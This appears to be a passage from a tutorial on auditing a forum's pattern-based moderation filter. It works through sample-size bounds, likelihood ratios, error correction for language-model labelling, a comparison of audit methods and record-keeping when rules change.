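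The moderators install the final version, which allows about 50,000 posts a day. After a week, the auditor reads a random sample of 300 allowed posts. None of them breaks the forum's rules.

By the 3/*n* rule, up to 1% of allowed posts could still be violations, or 500 a day. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives almost the same sample size for safety tests of AI models, where 299 clean trials rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes roughly independent trials, but spam often comes in bursts, so the auditor should draw posts from the whole week.

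Kaur also gives a formula for how well a clean result distinguishes a higher rate, *p*ᵤ, from a lower one, *p*ₛ. A clean sample of *n* posts multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by:

((1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ))ⁿ

If a sample of 300 posts contains no misses, the likelihood ratio of a 1% miss rate to a 0.5% miss rate is 0.22, so the odds of the higher rate fall to less than a quarter of what they were. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.86, which is hardly any evidence, although the difference between those two rates on this forum is 25 missed posts a day.

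Lawyers face a similar problem when they try to work out what a search of a large document collection missed. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes their "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin is too wide for a forum that needs to distinguish a miss rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. But if all 2,399 sampled posts were clean, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 0.13%, or 63 posts a day.

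A language model can make larger samples affordable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses a language model to label a sample every day. The team first tests the model on examples labeled by experts, and people keep checking a random portion of its labels.

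Suppose the forum's model reads 10,000 allowed posts and flags 140 of them (1.4%). Earlier tests suggest that it recognizes 90% of violations (*r*) and wrongly flags 1% of other posts (*f*). Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for such errors:

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (1.4% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) ≈ 0.45%

That is about 225 missed posts a day, compared with 700 if the auditor had assumed every flag was correct. This is consistent with the clean sample, because at a rate of 0.45%, about one in four samples of 300 posts would contain no violations.

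However, when violations are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the model's false positive rate. If the model wrongly flags 1.4% of ordinary posts instead of 1%, the same 140 flags are consistent with no violations at all. A moderator should therefore read all 140, which takes less time than reading 300 random posts.

In this case, the moderator confirms 40 violations, most of them phone numbers with dots, such as 212.555.0142. The phone rule's stated purpose covers only numbers with hyphens, so the rule does what it should. The moderators have to decide whether to widen the rule's purpose.

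Dobi and colleagues count views instead of posts, because one violation on the front page can reach more people than a hundred in rarely opened threads. They also found that their measurements correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so an auditor still needs the sample even when users don't complain.

### Which method finds which fault?

The table shows what each method could have found in the original five rules.

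| Fault | Pattern checker | Rule comparison | Test strings | Hit counts | Planted violations | Replay | Sample of allowed posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption covers any post with the link | No | Yes | Yes | If split by account | No | Yes | By luck |
| Link rule catches other sites | Yes | No | Yes | If split by host | With a near miss | Yes | No |
| Pill rule catches "vitamin pills" | Some checkers | No | Yes | A hint | With a near miss | Yes | No |
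| Phone rule catches no phone numbers | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | By luck |
| Insult rule misses "Idiot" and "idiots" | No | No | With the model's examples | No | No | With a broader rule to compare | By luck |

Test strings do best, partly because the example is small and its faults are simple. But they work only if somebody thinks of the right string, and nobody thought of the helpline or the novel.

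The sample works worst, even though someone has to read 300 posts. It contains only allowed posts, so it can't reveal anything a rule wrongly blocked. It is also too small to reliably catch what the rules missed. Under the old rules, it had about a one in six chance of including a phone number and a one in three chance of including a missed insult. It is most useful after the other methods, for putting an upper limit on how many posts the rules still miss.

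### What should the auditor record?

The next person to edit the filter needs to know which of these results still hold. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for AI systems that also suits a forum filter. The method labels each test result with the exact version it applies to, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so a change invalidates only the results it affects. Nobody has yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

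For the forum, the record should include:

- the patterns as the engine receives them, with their order, actions and default, and the engine's version
- the purpose of each rule, and every test string with the right answer and the name of whoever decided it
- errors the moderators chose to accept, such as "gluten-free pills"
- the dates, size and results of the replay and the sample, with the identifiers of the posts
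- the language model's version and instructions, which Pinterest also stores with each day's labels.

Different changes then call for different tests:

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| One pattern | Its test strings, the comparison with the other rules, and the replay |
| The order or an action | The comparison, all test strings, and the replay |
| The engine or its settings | All test strings and the planted violations |
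| What people post | The replay and the random sample |

Suppose the moderators want to block phone numbers with dots as well, so they change each hyphen between the digit groups to `[-.]`. A comparison program can prove that the new pattern catches everything the old one did. The edit then can't increase the number of missed posts, so the limit of 500 a day still holds without a new sample, provided that people's posts haven't changed. The moderators still need to run the new pattern on past posts, because it may catch something harmless with the same form.
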